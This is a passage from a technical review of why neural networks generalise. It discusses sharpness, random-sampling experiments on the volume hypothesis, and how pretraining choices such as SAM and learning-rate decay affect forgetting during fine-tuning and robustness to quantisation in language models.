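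Suppose x = (2, 1), y = 3 and the true coefficients are (1, 1). The lowest-norm solution is (1.5, 0), with a sharpness of 24, and the flattest is (0, 3), with a sharpness of 12. Gradient descent with very small steps from small, equal weights ends near the lowest-norm solution. With larger steps, it moves away from solutions that are too sharp and tends to stop at one of the first stable ones it reaches. If it stops exactly at the stability limit, the results are as follows, where the error is the average squared error on new inputs that are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

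| Learning rate | Sharpness limit | Coefficients | Sum of coefficients | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.083 | above 24 | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.09 | 22.2 | (1.28, 0.44) | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| 0.10 | 20 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 16.7 | (0.58, 1.83) | 2.42 | 0.87 |
| 0.15 | 13.3 | (0.17, 2.67) | 2.83 | 3.47 |

The best learning rate depends on the true rule. The smallest rates would be best if the true coefficients were (1.5, 0), and the largest stable rate would be best if they were (0, 3).

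*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* analyses the case where every true coefficient is 1 and concludes that neither the lowest norm nor the lowest sharpness minimises the error. Its formula for the error contains an algebra mistake, but the conclusion still holds after correction. The flattest solution does especially badly because it divides the label by the smallest input, which may be close to zero. When the inputs are the absolute values of Gaussian numbers, the expected error of this solution is infinite.

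For classification, the paper gives an example in which the flattest solution does better. One class is a single point at the origin, and the other lies on a sphere around it. The training data are the origin and one point from the sphere. The comparison fixes the length of the weight vector, excluding the bias. The solution with the widest margin puts the boundary halfway between the two training points, while the flattest puts it through the origin. If the second class is spread almost evenly over a sphere in many dimensions, the halfway boundary misclassifies nearly all of that class, and the boundary through the origin misclassifies about half. If the class is tightly clustered, both boundaries classify nearly all of it correctly.

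## Networks found by random guessing

Gradient noise, step size and the starting weights all affect which minimum SGD reaches, but a network might generalise well at most of the minima it could have reached. Guess and Check tests this by removing the optimiser. It repeatedly draws all of a network's weights at random from a fixed distribution and keeps only the draws that classify every training example correctly. These networks are found without gradients, so anything they get right on new data must come from the architecture, the distribution of the random weights, or the training examples. If SGD does better with the same architecture, the difference is due to the optimiser.

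The volume hypothesis, which says that good solutions fill most of the space that fits the training data, predicts that this difference is small.

Guess and Check is extremely slow. If random networks assigned labels by coin toss, about one in 65,536 would fit 16 two-class labels, and one in 4.3 billion would fit 32. With ten classes, fitting 30 labels would take about 10³⁰ draws. Direct tests have therefore used a few dozen examples and two classes.

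### Random weights favour simple functions

The main theoretical reason to expect a small difference comes from Valle-Pérez, Mingard, Louis and their colleagues, who argue that networks with random weights already prefer simple functions. A single neuron shows the effect. Suppose it outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where each input is +1 or −1. There are four possible inputs and 16 ways to label them. If the weights and the bias are independent draws from the same Gaussian, the 16 functions have these probabilities:

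| Functions | How many | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 10.8% |
| Copy or reverse one input | 4 | 10.8% |
| Single out one of the four inputs | 8 | 4.4% |
| Parity or its reverse | 2 | 0 |

In larger networks the differences are much greater. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found that the probability of a function under random weights varies over many orders of magnitude in several standard architectures (*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, 2018). Zhang, Reid and colleagues drew random weights 100 million times for a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 rectifiers (*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, 2021). Some functions came up often enough for the team to estimate their probabilities, and the most probable gave every input the same label. There are 2¹²⁸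 ways to label the network's 128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so if all were equally likely, 100 million draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice.

Let P(f) be the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. If f fits the training data, Guess and Check returns it with probability P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Mingard and colleagues reported that SGD returns functions with roughly the same probabilities. They regard the optimiser as a second-order effect because P(f) varies so widely between functions. If one function is 10¹⁰ times as probable as another and SGD favours the second by a factor of 1,000, SGD will still find the first 10⁷ times as often.

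A simple theorem links P(f) to error on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, every function f that fits them all has an error rate of at most

[ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / m.

For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a function with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰ has an error of at most 4.6 per cent. For a function with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, the formula gives a limit of more than 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing.

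Zhang, Reid and colleagues compared P(f) with flatness as a predictor of test error. In the seven-input network, flatter solutions tended to have a higher P(f). On two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, flatness correlated with test error under plain SGD, but the correlation could break down under Adam or Entropy-SGD. Rescaling the layers also broke the correlation, although further training soon returned flatness to its usual value. The correlation between log P(f) and test error held under both the change of optimiser and the rescaling.

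Rescaling can't affect P(f), which is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute the function f. Flatness describes the loss around a single weight setting, so it can correlate with P(f) on average and still be misleading for particular settings.

Mingard and colleagues' comparison is good evidence that probable functions generalise, but not that SGD adds little. Two procedures can produce each function with probabilities that match to within a few orders of magnitude and still differ noticeably in average test error. The comparison also relied on an approximation that treats layers as infinitely wide, so later teams sampled finite networks directly.

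### Two thousand networks and sixteen images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) supported the volume hypothesis in *Loss landscapes are all you need*. They compared networks trained by SGD with networks found by Guess and Check at similar training loss, corrected for the size of the weights, and found similar test accuracy. Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and attributed the similarity to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised SGD.

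In one experiment, Peleg and Hein fitted LeNet, an early convolutional network, to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 networks each with SGD and Guess and Check. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, the SGD networks averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on test images and the Guess and Check networks 82.8 per cent. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales the weights to the size of each layer, the SGD average rose to 96.3 per cent, while the Guess and Check average stayed about the same.

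Starting weights as large as 1 give this network very large scores. Once an image's correct class leads by 20, the slope of the logistic loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so SGD almost stops, even if a small change to the image would alter the decision. At a lead of 1, the slope is 0.27, and training continues to move the boundary away from the image. Guess and Check is unaffected because rescaling a layer doesn't change the network's decisions.

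Even so, the random networks did far better than chance. Guess and Check, which uses no gradients, was 33 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss, compared with 46 for SGD. But SGD's error was still much lower, at 3.7 per cent against 17.2 per cent.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. They ended up much like networks that SGD had trained from ordinary starting weights. So for this task, the best solutions are only a small part of those that fit the training data, and SGD moves towards them.

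Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with fully connected and small residual networks, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with up to 32 training images. Larger layers improved SGD but made little difference to Guess and Check, and they did not change the probability that random weights would fit the training images. Extra layers made Guess and Check worse and left SGD unchanged or worse, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful with more data.

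Chiang and colleagues had found that larger layers helped Guess and Check, but that result depended on how they corrected for weight size. They divided a network's scores by the product of its layers' weight norms. When Peleg and Hein divided instead by an estimate of how fast the scores can change as the image changes, the trend reversed. Average test accuracy needs no such correction, so it is the safer basis for comparing architectures.

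### Typical networks at low training loss

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that random networks generalised better than networks trained with SGD. They treated each weight as the coordinate of an atom and the training loss as energy, then used simulation methods from physics to estimate how much of the weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. The "entropy" in the title is the logarithm of that volume, as in physics. To keep the volume finite, they confined every weight to ±2/√W, where W is the layer size.

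A typical convolutional network with 362 weights and a training loss of 0.04 on 250 MNIST images scored about 76 per cent on test images, compared with 68 per cent for SGD networks at the same loss. As a check, the team simulated ordinary physical motion at low temperature. Test accuracy rose slowly towards 76 per cent, even when they compared only moments with a loss between 0.04 and 0.041. Typical networks also beat SGD on house prices, 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and a small task with two spirals of points. They were slightly better or about equal on a chemical task where SGD already did well. The advantage shrank as layers grew, and disappeared in one test at a layer size of 1,000.

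Differences in the amount of training data might explain the disagreement, but the number of examples alone is a poor measure of how much data a task has. Peleg and Hein had at most 32 training examples, and Yang and colleagues had up to 2,500. Yet typical networks beat SGD by a wide margin on the two-spiral task, which had only 40 training points. Those points cover a flat square fairly well, whereas 32 images are very few in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

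The two teams also set different conditions for accepting a network. Guess and Check accepts any network that gets the training examples right, however narrowly. Yang and colleagues compared networks at equal training loss. Because the weights had to stay inside the box, a network had to separate the classes clearly to reach a low loss, and couldn't just scale up its scores. On MNIST, the accuracy of a typical network kept rising as the training loss fell from about 0.4 to 0.02. The stricter condition may therefore explain some of the difference that seems to come from the amount of data.

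### Counting networks with a random walk

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, varied the amount of data while keeping the rest of the method fixed. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so volume is a count of weight settings. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings. They trained it to recognise all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, from 30, 300 or 600 examples.

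Guess and Check could never fit so many labels. Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which comes from statistical physics. Yang and colleagues also based their simulations on it. The algorithm estimates g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, as follows.

1. Set every g(A, Q) to 1, every visit count to 0, and a factor f to e, about 2.718.
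2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically three to nine, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if that ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise restore the old weights.
4. Multiply g for the current pair of accuracies by f, and add 1 to its visit count.
5. Once the visit counts are nearly equal, reset them to 0 and replace f by its square root. A typical rule asks that every count exceed 80 per cent of the average.
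6. Stop when ln f has fallen to 2⁻¹⁷, which takes 17 square roots.

At first the random walk mostly visits common accuracies, so their values of g grow and step 3 starts to reject moves towards them, which pushes the walk towards rarer accuracies. Suppose one pair of accuracies has 1,000 times as many settings as another. Random flips are then 1,000 times as likely to propose a move from the rare pair to the common one as a move back. If the estimates of g also have a ratio of 1,000, the walk accepts only one in 1,000 of the proposed moves to the common pair, and it visits both pairs equally often. Equal visits are therefore a sign that the estimates are right.

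To save time, Pakman and colleagues restricted the walk to networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a range about ten points wide around the most common value. Several walks covered overlapping parts of this range and occasionally exchanged weights. The longest run still took 645 hours.

Among networks with no training errors, the number of networks at each test accuracy fell steeply on either side of its peak, so a randomly chosen one would almost certainly have a test accuracy near the peak. The table compares the accuracy at this peak with the accuracies from gradient training, in per cent. For the gradient runs, the team used BinaryConnect, which stores ordinary weights, uses only their signs when the network makes predictions, and updates the stored values. They used Adam for the updates, either on the whole training set or on small batches.

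| Training images | Network | MNIST, random | MNIST, full batch | MNIST, small batches | Fashion, random | Fashion, full batch | Fashion, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Extra layer | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Larger layer | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
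| 300 | Extra layer | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
| 300 | Larger layer | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| 600 | Extra layer | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Larger layer | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Networks trained with full batches outperformed those found by random guessing by 26.8 percentage points with 30 images, 13.6 with 300 and 10.7 with 600, averaged over the six combinations of network and dataset. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data is scarce, and that the architecture's bias becomes the main influence as data grows. In their view, this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues.

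The trend is less regular between 300 and 600 images. With small batches, gradient training's lead over random networks grew in three of the six combinations, but accuracy varied so much between runs that these changes may be noise. Gradient training was ahead by at least 5.4 points in every comparison, so the networks never reached the regime that Yang and colleagues describe.

Percentage points also understate the optimiser's role when accuracy is high. On MNIST, random base networks made 1.7 times as many test errors as full-batch ones with 30 images, 2.0 times as many with 300 and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the advantage of gradient training grew by this measure. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio for the same network fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so the conclusion holds there by either measure.

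More data did make random networks more alike, since the peak in the count became narrower in every case. Larger layers raised the accuracy of random networks in five of six comparisons, but only by one to two and a half points. Pakman and colleagues caution that networks with two-valued weights differ from ordinary ones. And 600 images are only 1 per cent of MNIST's training set, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the gap would close with ordinary amounts of data.

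### Larger layers and more layers in matrix factorisation

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) settles the question with a theorem for one simple kind of network, used for matrix factorisation. The task is to recover a hidden matrix from a few measurements of it. The matrix has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of just a few rows. The network's estimate is the product of its weight matrices, one per layer, and some versions apply a nonlinear function between them.

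Suppose the hidden matrix has rank one and rows (1, 2) and (3, ?). The second row must then be three times the first, so the missing number is 6. A method generalises if it fills in 6 when given the other three numbers.

Guess and Check fails at this when the layers are very large. Each entry of a product of two random matrices is a sum with one term per hidden unit. As the number of units grows, the four entries become independent Gaussian numbers, so matching the first three gives no information about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues prove that, as layer size goes to infinity, Guess and Check generalises no better than a random network chosen without using the data. For Gaussian weights, its advantage over such a network shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the layer size. The theorem holds at any fixed depth, but any nonlinear function in the network must be antisymmetric,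 which excludes rectifiers.

Gradient descent succeeds in some of the same cases. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had already proved that gradient descent recovers the hidden matrix with a probability that approaches one as the layers grow, given two linear layers, suitable measurements and very small starting weights. According to Alexander and colleagues, this is the first proven case in which Guess and Check does worse than gradient descent.

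Adding layers has the opposite effect. Every random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and in a long product the most stretched direction dominates. If each factor doubled the ratio between the largest stretch and the next largest, ten factors would raise it to about 1,000. The product is then close to rank one, and if its first three entries are 1, 2 and 3, the fourth must be close to 6. Alexander and colleagues prove that Guess and Check's probability of failure falls at least as fast as one over the number of layers. This second theorem assumes linear layers, a hidden matrix of rank one, products rescaled to a fixed length, and measurements that respond to every low-rank matrix. Measuring single entries, as in the example, does not meet the last condition.

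In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, gradient descent with linear layers did well at every width and depth tested. Guess and Check did worse with wider layers but better with more layers.

Peleg and Hein's finding that extra layers hurt Guess and Check on images need not contradict this result. Deep linear products tend to have low rank, as the hidden matrix did, so the architecture suited the task. Adding rectifier layers to a random network may favour functions that suit handwritten digits less well. The first theorem fixes how closely the guess must fit the measurements, then lets the layers widen. As the paper acknowledges, a stricter requirement at each width might still lead to good generalisation.

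### Measuring the volume around one trained network

Nobody can count all the weight settings of a language model that fit its training data, but researchers can estimate the volume of the region around one trained network where its predictions stay nearly the same. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from the trained weights and move in a random direction until the predictions have changed by more than a set amount. They record the distance r and repeat this for many directions. For a network with n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ.

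The power n makes this average very hard to estimate. In a network with a million weights, a direction that is 1 per cent longer than another counts 10⁴³²¹ times as much, so the longest direction in the sample almost entirely determines the result. Random directions also tend to miss the long ones. Suppose a region extends a distance of 1 along half of 1,000 perpendicular axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10, but a random direction has components along all the axes, and the short ones usually limit its length to about 1.4. The typical estimate is therefore too small by a factor of about 10⁸⁵⁰. Scherlis and Belrose found errors of millions of orders of magnitude in real networks.

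Taking more samples hardly helps, so they sample long directions more often and correct for this bias afterwards. For large networks, they find these directions from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores. The corrected estimate can still be far too low, but the chance that it is too high by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m. They can therefore treat the larger of two estimates as the better one.

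The volume may also be infinite. If a pixel is blank in every image, the weights attached to it can take any value without changing a prediction. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this problem by measuring the probability that random starting weights would fall in the region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put that probability at about one in 10^360,000,000.

Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a held-out set. This poisoned network fitted its training images but generalised worse than an ordinary network, and its final region was smaller, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But for much of training its region was larger, and it became smaller than the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit. They don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes, so the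 ranking of similar networks is more reliable than the estimates themselves, and the ranking is reliable only when the difference is large.

### More training data finds sharper solutions

Poisoned networks have small volumes and generalise badly, but *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* shows that more training data can reverse this relationship between volume and generalisation. Fan, Sandlund and Ko trained networks on different fractions of MNIST, then measured every network's volume using the loss on the same 60 images. They defined this volume as the region around the network that can be reached in a straight line while the loss stays below 0.1.

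A network trained on all 60,000 images also fits the 60, so it is one of the solutions that training on the 60 could have found. It scored 97.7 per cent on test images, compared with 67.5 per cent for networks trained on the 60 alone. But its minimum was sharper, with a much smaller volume in the small dataset's loss landscape, and training on the small dataset never found it. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets.

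In the MNIST experiment, the networks trained on less data also looked flatter at loss thresholds other than 0.1 and by most statistics of the distances. Their flatness therefore doesn't seem to be just an effect of confidence, although a network trained on only 60 images can push their loss very low and so has more room below 0.1.

The paper uses volume to explain why small datasets lead to poor solutions. On 60 images, solutions that generalise badly fill most of the low-loss space, and training finds one of them. Adding images shrinks almost every region, but the regions of poor solutions shrink fastest, until a region that was relatively small becomes the largest. In a fully connected network on MNIST, the longest distance to the edge fell roughly as the number of images to the power −0.18, so 1,000 times as many images reduced it to about 28 per cent of its original length.

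Within a single dataset, flatter solutions still tended to do better. Training with SAM or with small batches gave larger volumes and higher test accuracy. Adding wrongly labelled images also reduced the volume more than adding correctly labelled ones, so most sharp solutions are presumably bad. The relationship between volume and test accuracy therefore depends on what the experimenter changes, as it did for sharpness when Mason-Williams and colleagues compared learning rates with augmentation.

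The evidence for the volume hypothesis was weaker on two other tasks, spiral classification and modular addition. With enough data, training sometimes found a solution that occupied less volume than solutions from larger datasets. The paper suggests that many small solutions of the same kind could together occupy more volume than a few large ones. The method can't test this because it measures only one solution at a time.

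### What "volume" means, and whether it explains anything

These studies measure several different quantities under the name of volume.

| Weights included in the volume | Used by | Depends on test labels? |
|---|---|---|
| All that compute one particular function | Zhang, Reid and colleagues | No |
| All with a given training accuracy or loss and a given test performance | Pakman and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Yes |
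| Those around one network that give nearly the same predictions | Scherlis and Belrose | No |
| Those around one network that keep the training loss low | *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* | No |

The largest region of weights that fit the training data can generalise well even when most fitting weights do not. Suppose one good region has a volume of 100 and 1,000 separate bad regions each have a volume of 1. A random guess that fits the data then lands in a bad region 91 per cent of the time. Evidence that trained networks sit in large regions therefore does not show that most fitting weights generalise, which is the claim that Guess and Check tests.

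Pakman and colleagues have a more basic objection to the hypothesis, even in the form they tested. They write that volume, as a foundational explanation, is "either tautological or ill-defined", because whether a network generalises depends on the test data as well as the training data. In the example with one data point and two optimisers, the amount of space around each solution can't determine which rule produced the label.

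They prefer to start from simplicity bias, which is a property of the architecture and the distribution of its weights. If random weights compute the true rule with probability p, Guess and Check needs on average at most 1/p draws. It is in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p functions, and by classical learning theory the number of examples needed to choose well from such a list grows with ln(1/p). The same quantity appears in the bound on error from P(f). On this account, good solutions have a large volume because the true rule is simple. When random weights rarely or never compute the true rule, as with parity for a single neuron, the same bias hinders generalisation.

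The charge of tautology applies more to the explanation than to the experiments. Saying that networks generalise because most networks that fit the data generalise does not explain why most of them do. But whether most of them do is still an empirical question, and Peleg and Hein found a task where SGD did much better than the typical network that fit the data.

Scherlis and Belrose offer a version of the hypothesis that divides the credit explicitly. For two regions of low training loss, A and B,

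log [P(A)/P(B)] = log (volume ratio) + log (density ratio),

where P is the probability that training ends in a region and the density ratio says how strongly training favours A over B for equal volume. If good solutions fill 10 per cent of the space and training reaches them 90 per cent of the time, the volume ratio is 1/9 and the outcome ratio is 9, so training must favour good solutions by a factor of 81. Scherlis and Belrose think it likely that the volume term is usually the larger of the two, though they reject the stronger claim that training samples exactly in proportion to volume. They also suggest that adaptive methods such as Adam partly undo the architecture's preference for simple functions, which would fit reports that this preference weakens under Muon.

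The density term seems to be larger in Pakman and colleagues' binary networks. The number of fitting networks falls steeply away from the peak, yet gradient training ended on average 5 to 30 points above it. Training reaches these rare solutions so regularly that it must favour them strongly enough to outweigh their small volume.

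## Language models with equal pretraining loss

Generalisation is less of a puzzle for large language models than for image classifiers. Pretraining, their first and longest stage of training, teaches them to predict words in a huge body of text. Most of that text is new to the model when it trains on it, so the loss is nearly the same on training text and fresh text. But developers rarely use a model straight after pretraining. They fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller dataset such as program code or instructions, and often quantise it, rounding its weights to a few bits to make it cheaper to run. These changes can affect two models with the same pretraining loss very differently.

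### Equal loss and different features

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, first argued that the width of minima matters for language models whose losses are equal. They trained models to fill in hidden words in artificial text. They knew the rules that generated the text, so they could compute the true probability of every word and, from that, the lowest possible loss. They could also generate unlimited text, so overfitting was not a factor.

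The researchers froze each model and fitted a linear classifier to its internal features to test what the model had learned. For text from a random grammar, the classifier had to identify grammatical categories at different positions in a sentence.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
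| Lookup table of true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

Adversarial training added an objective designed to make the features less useful for later tasks without raising the pretraining loss. The lookup table showed that good predictions don't guarantee useful features. Its features were the correct probabilities, so it predicted perfectly, but they were the least useful for later tasks.

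On a third task, the ordinary model scored 55.7 per cent with a Hessian trace of 8.0, and the adversarial one scored 50.2 per cent with a trace of 19.3. The adversarial objective targeted the features directly, so this pair doesn't show that sharpness harmed them. Liu and colleagues made a more natural comparison by continuing to train after the pretraining loss had levelled off. The trace kept falling and accuracy kept rising.

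They also proved that SGD with very small steps lowers the trace of the Hessian once a model predicts the true probabilities. The gradient noise persists at that point because the hidden word is still uncertain. Suppose the hidden word is "the" with probability 0.9, and the model expresses this probability through a single score. The gradient with respect to that score is −0.1 when the word is "the" and 0.9 when it isn't, so its average square is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The curvature of the loss with respect to the score is also 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

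The same equality holds for all the weights together, so the fluctuation of the gradients equals the trace exactly. In the linear networks of Xu and colleagues, unequal noise made these two quantities differ, and SGD could prefer sharper solutions. The two cannot differ under cross-entropy if the model's probabilities are exactly right. Real language models are not that accurate, and Liu and colleagues used AdamW rather than SGD in their experiments, so the theorem explains their results only loosely.

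A second theorem connects the trace to what a model learns when it is trained to fill in a missing bracket in a sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. One solution uses two neurons to compute the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Others combine many random neurons whose outputs partly cancel. Cancellation raises the trace, so the flattest solution counts brackets, and its features transfer to sequences with unequal numbers of each. The network has no biases, as in the version of the parity task where all the flattest networks generalised.

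### More pretraining can make fine-tuning worse

Pretraining for longer lowers the loss, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that it can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They compared copies of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, that its developers had saved during training and published. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the longer-trained copy scored up to 3 per cent lower on a test of instruction following and about 2 per cent lower on science questions. Its general scores fell to the level of a copy trained on half as many tokens. OLMo-7B showed no such reversal on the same tests, up to 3 trillion tokens.

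Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. In smaller models, they found that a fixed amount of random noise in the weights did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. In a related result, *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining could make OLMo less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

A two-layer linear network shows how the damage from noise can outweigh the improvement in loss. The network multiplies two d × d matrices and learns the features of its task one at a time, the strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². If noise of variance γ² is later added to every weight, the same feature adds 2dγ²σ to the expected loss. Learning the feature therefore lowers the expected loss under noise only if σ is greater than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ² = 0.001, that threshold is 0.2. A feature of strength 1 lowers the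 loss by 1 and adds 0.2 under noise, whereas one of strength 0.1 lowers it by 0.01 and adds 0.02. Part of the extra sensitivity therefore comes from the function itself, since a more accurate function uses more features and each one increases the loss caused by noise.

Training length may not be the only cause. The published OLMo copies come from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later copies also had lower learning rates. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* attributes the problem mainly to that decay. In SmolLM 3B, sharpness and forgetting after fine-tuning both rose suddenly when the pretraining learning rate began to fall. The paper acknowledges that this evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in each of their smaller runs and still found that sensitivity grew with the number of tokens. But longer runs also spend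 more steps at low learning rates, so this result doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

The same paper also found that, at equal fine-tuning loss, larger fine-tuning steps rotated a model's internal features further from their original directions and caused more forgetting. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced the damage from overtraining by changing gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss, or by mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data.

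### Distance and curvature

If overtrained models forget because they are sharp, then pretraining them towards wider minima should help. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this directly. They start from an approximation. Let θ be the pretrained weights, Δ the change that fine-tuning makes to them, and H the Hessian of the pretraining loss L. Then

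L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

After long pretraining the gradient ∇L(θ) should be small, which leaves the last term. Dividing ΔᵀHΔ by the squared distance ‖Δ‖² gives κ, the curvature in the direction of the change, so

forgetting ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ.

In an invented example, fine-tuning moves each of two models by a squared distance of 0.01, and the curvature in that direction is 20 for the first model and 100 for the second. The pretraining loss then rises by 0.1 in the first model and by 0.5 in the second.

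Only curvature along the direction in which the weights move affects forgetting. If the loss has curvature 100 in one direction and none in any other, and 1 per cent of the squared movement lies along that direction, κ is 1. A model can therefore have a very large top eigenvalue and forget little. Nobody knows during pretraining which direction a later user will need, so Watts and colleagues used methods that lower curvature more generally. One was SAM, which minimises the loss after a small step of the weights that increases it. The others were a higher peak learning rate and a shorter period of learning-rate decay.

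### What sharpness-aware pretraining changed

Watts and colleagues pretrained models of 20, 60 and 150 million weights in over 80 runs, on 4 to 192 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned them in about 3,500 runs on program code, mathematics, instructions and text about music. For each pretrained model they tried many fine-tuning learning rates and recorded the least forgetting at each level of fine-tuning loss, so a model couldn't look robust merely because it had learned less in fine-tuning. They also tuned the pretraining learning rate for AdamW and reused it for SAM, a choice that favours AdamW.

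In models with 60 million weights pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on StarCoder, a collection of program code, raised the AdamW model's pretraining loss by about 0.5. At the same fine-tuning loss, the SAM model's pretraining loss rose by about 0.1, which is 80 per cent less forgetting. The gap between the two models widened as the number of pretraining tokens grew. It was smallest when they were fine-tuned on the instruction dataset, perhaps because that dataset resembles the pretraining text most closely.

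Watts and colleagues found that SAM models forgot less than AdamW models with equal pretraining loss. They compared models at equal loss to rule out the possibility that SAM only trains more slowly, so that its models stop at an earlier and less fragile stage. On code, music and one of the mathematics datasets, the AdamW models became more fragile as their pretraining loss approached 3.43, while the SAM models kept improving.

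Changing the learning rate had similar effects without SAM. Higher peak rates reduced forgetting on StarCoder, even when they were too high to give the lowest pretraining loss. Decaying the rate over the last 20 per cent of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying it over the last 5 per cent, the shortest period tested, gave the least forgetting relative to how much the model learned.

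The benefit also appeared without fine-tuning. For 60-million-weight models trained on 24 billion tokens, rounding the weights to four bits raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and by 0.08 with SAM. At the largest token budgets, the rise was two to three times smaller with SAM than with AdamW.

SAM roughly doubles the computation per step, so these comparisons use equal numbers of tokens but not equal computation. Using SAM only for the last 10 per cent of training, while the learning rate decayed, kept much of the benefit and added about 10 per cent to the computation. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for a similar method for Muon by choosing the uphill move from gradients that the optimiser has already computed. Over T steps, this needs T + 1 gradient computations instead of 2T.

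Watts and colleagues then applied SAM to OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained one copy on a further 50 billion tokens with SAM and another with the usual AdamW recipe. Before fine-tuning, the SAM copy was slightly worse, averaging 42.9 on ten benchmarks against 43.2. At matched fine-tuning loss, its benchmark average then fell less:

- 31 per cent less after fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems
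- 22 per cent less on StackMathQA, which contains mathematics questions from the web
- 35 per cent less on Tülu-3, a collection of instructions

The results for MusicPile are unclear. The paper's results section describes the SAM copy as more robust on all four datasets, but its conclusion says that SAM did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile.

Four-bit quantisation lowered the average to 38.9 for the AdamW copy and 40.6 for the SAM copy. Measured from 43.2, the SAM copy's degradation was 40 per cent smaller. Most of the difference comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, on which the quantised AdamW copy scored 21.6 and the SAM copy 35.2. That gap accounts for 1.36 of SAM's 1.71-point lead in the average. On the other nine benchmarks, SAM still reduced the degradation, but only by about 17 per cent.

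### Learning-rate decay in larger models

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) examines quantisation at larger scale, using saved copies of public language models with up to 32 billion weights. In SmolLM3, the error from rounding stayed roughly constant while the model trained on about 10 trillion tokens at a fixed learning rate, then rose sharply when the rate began to fall.

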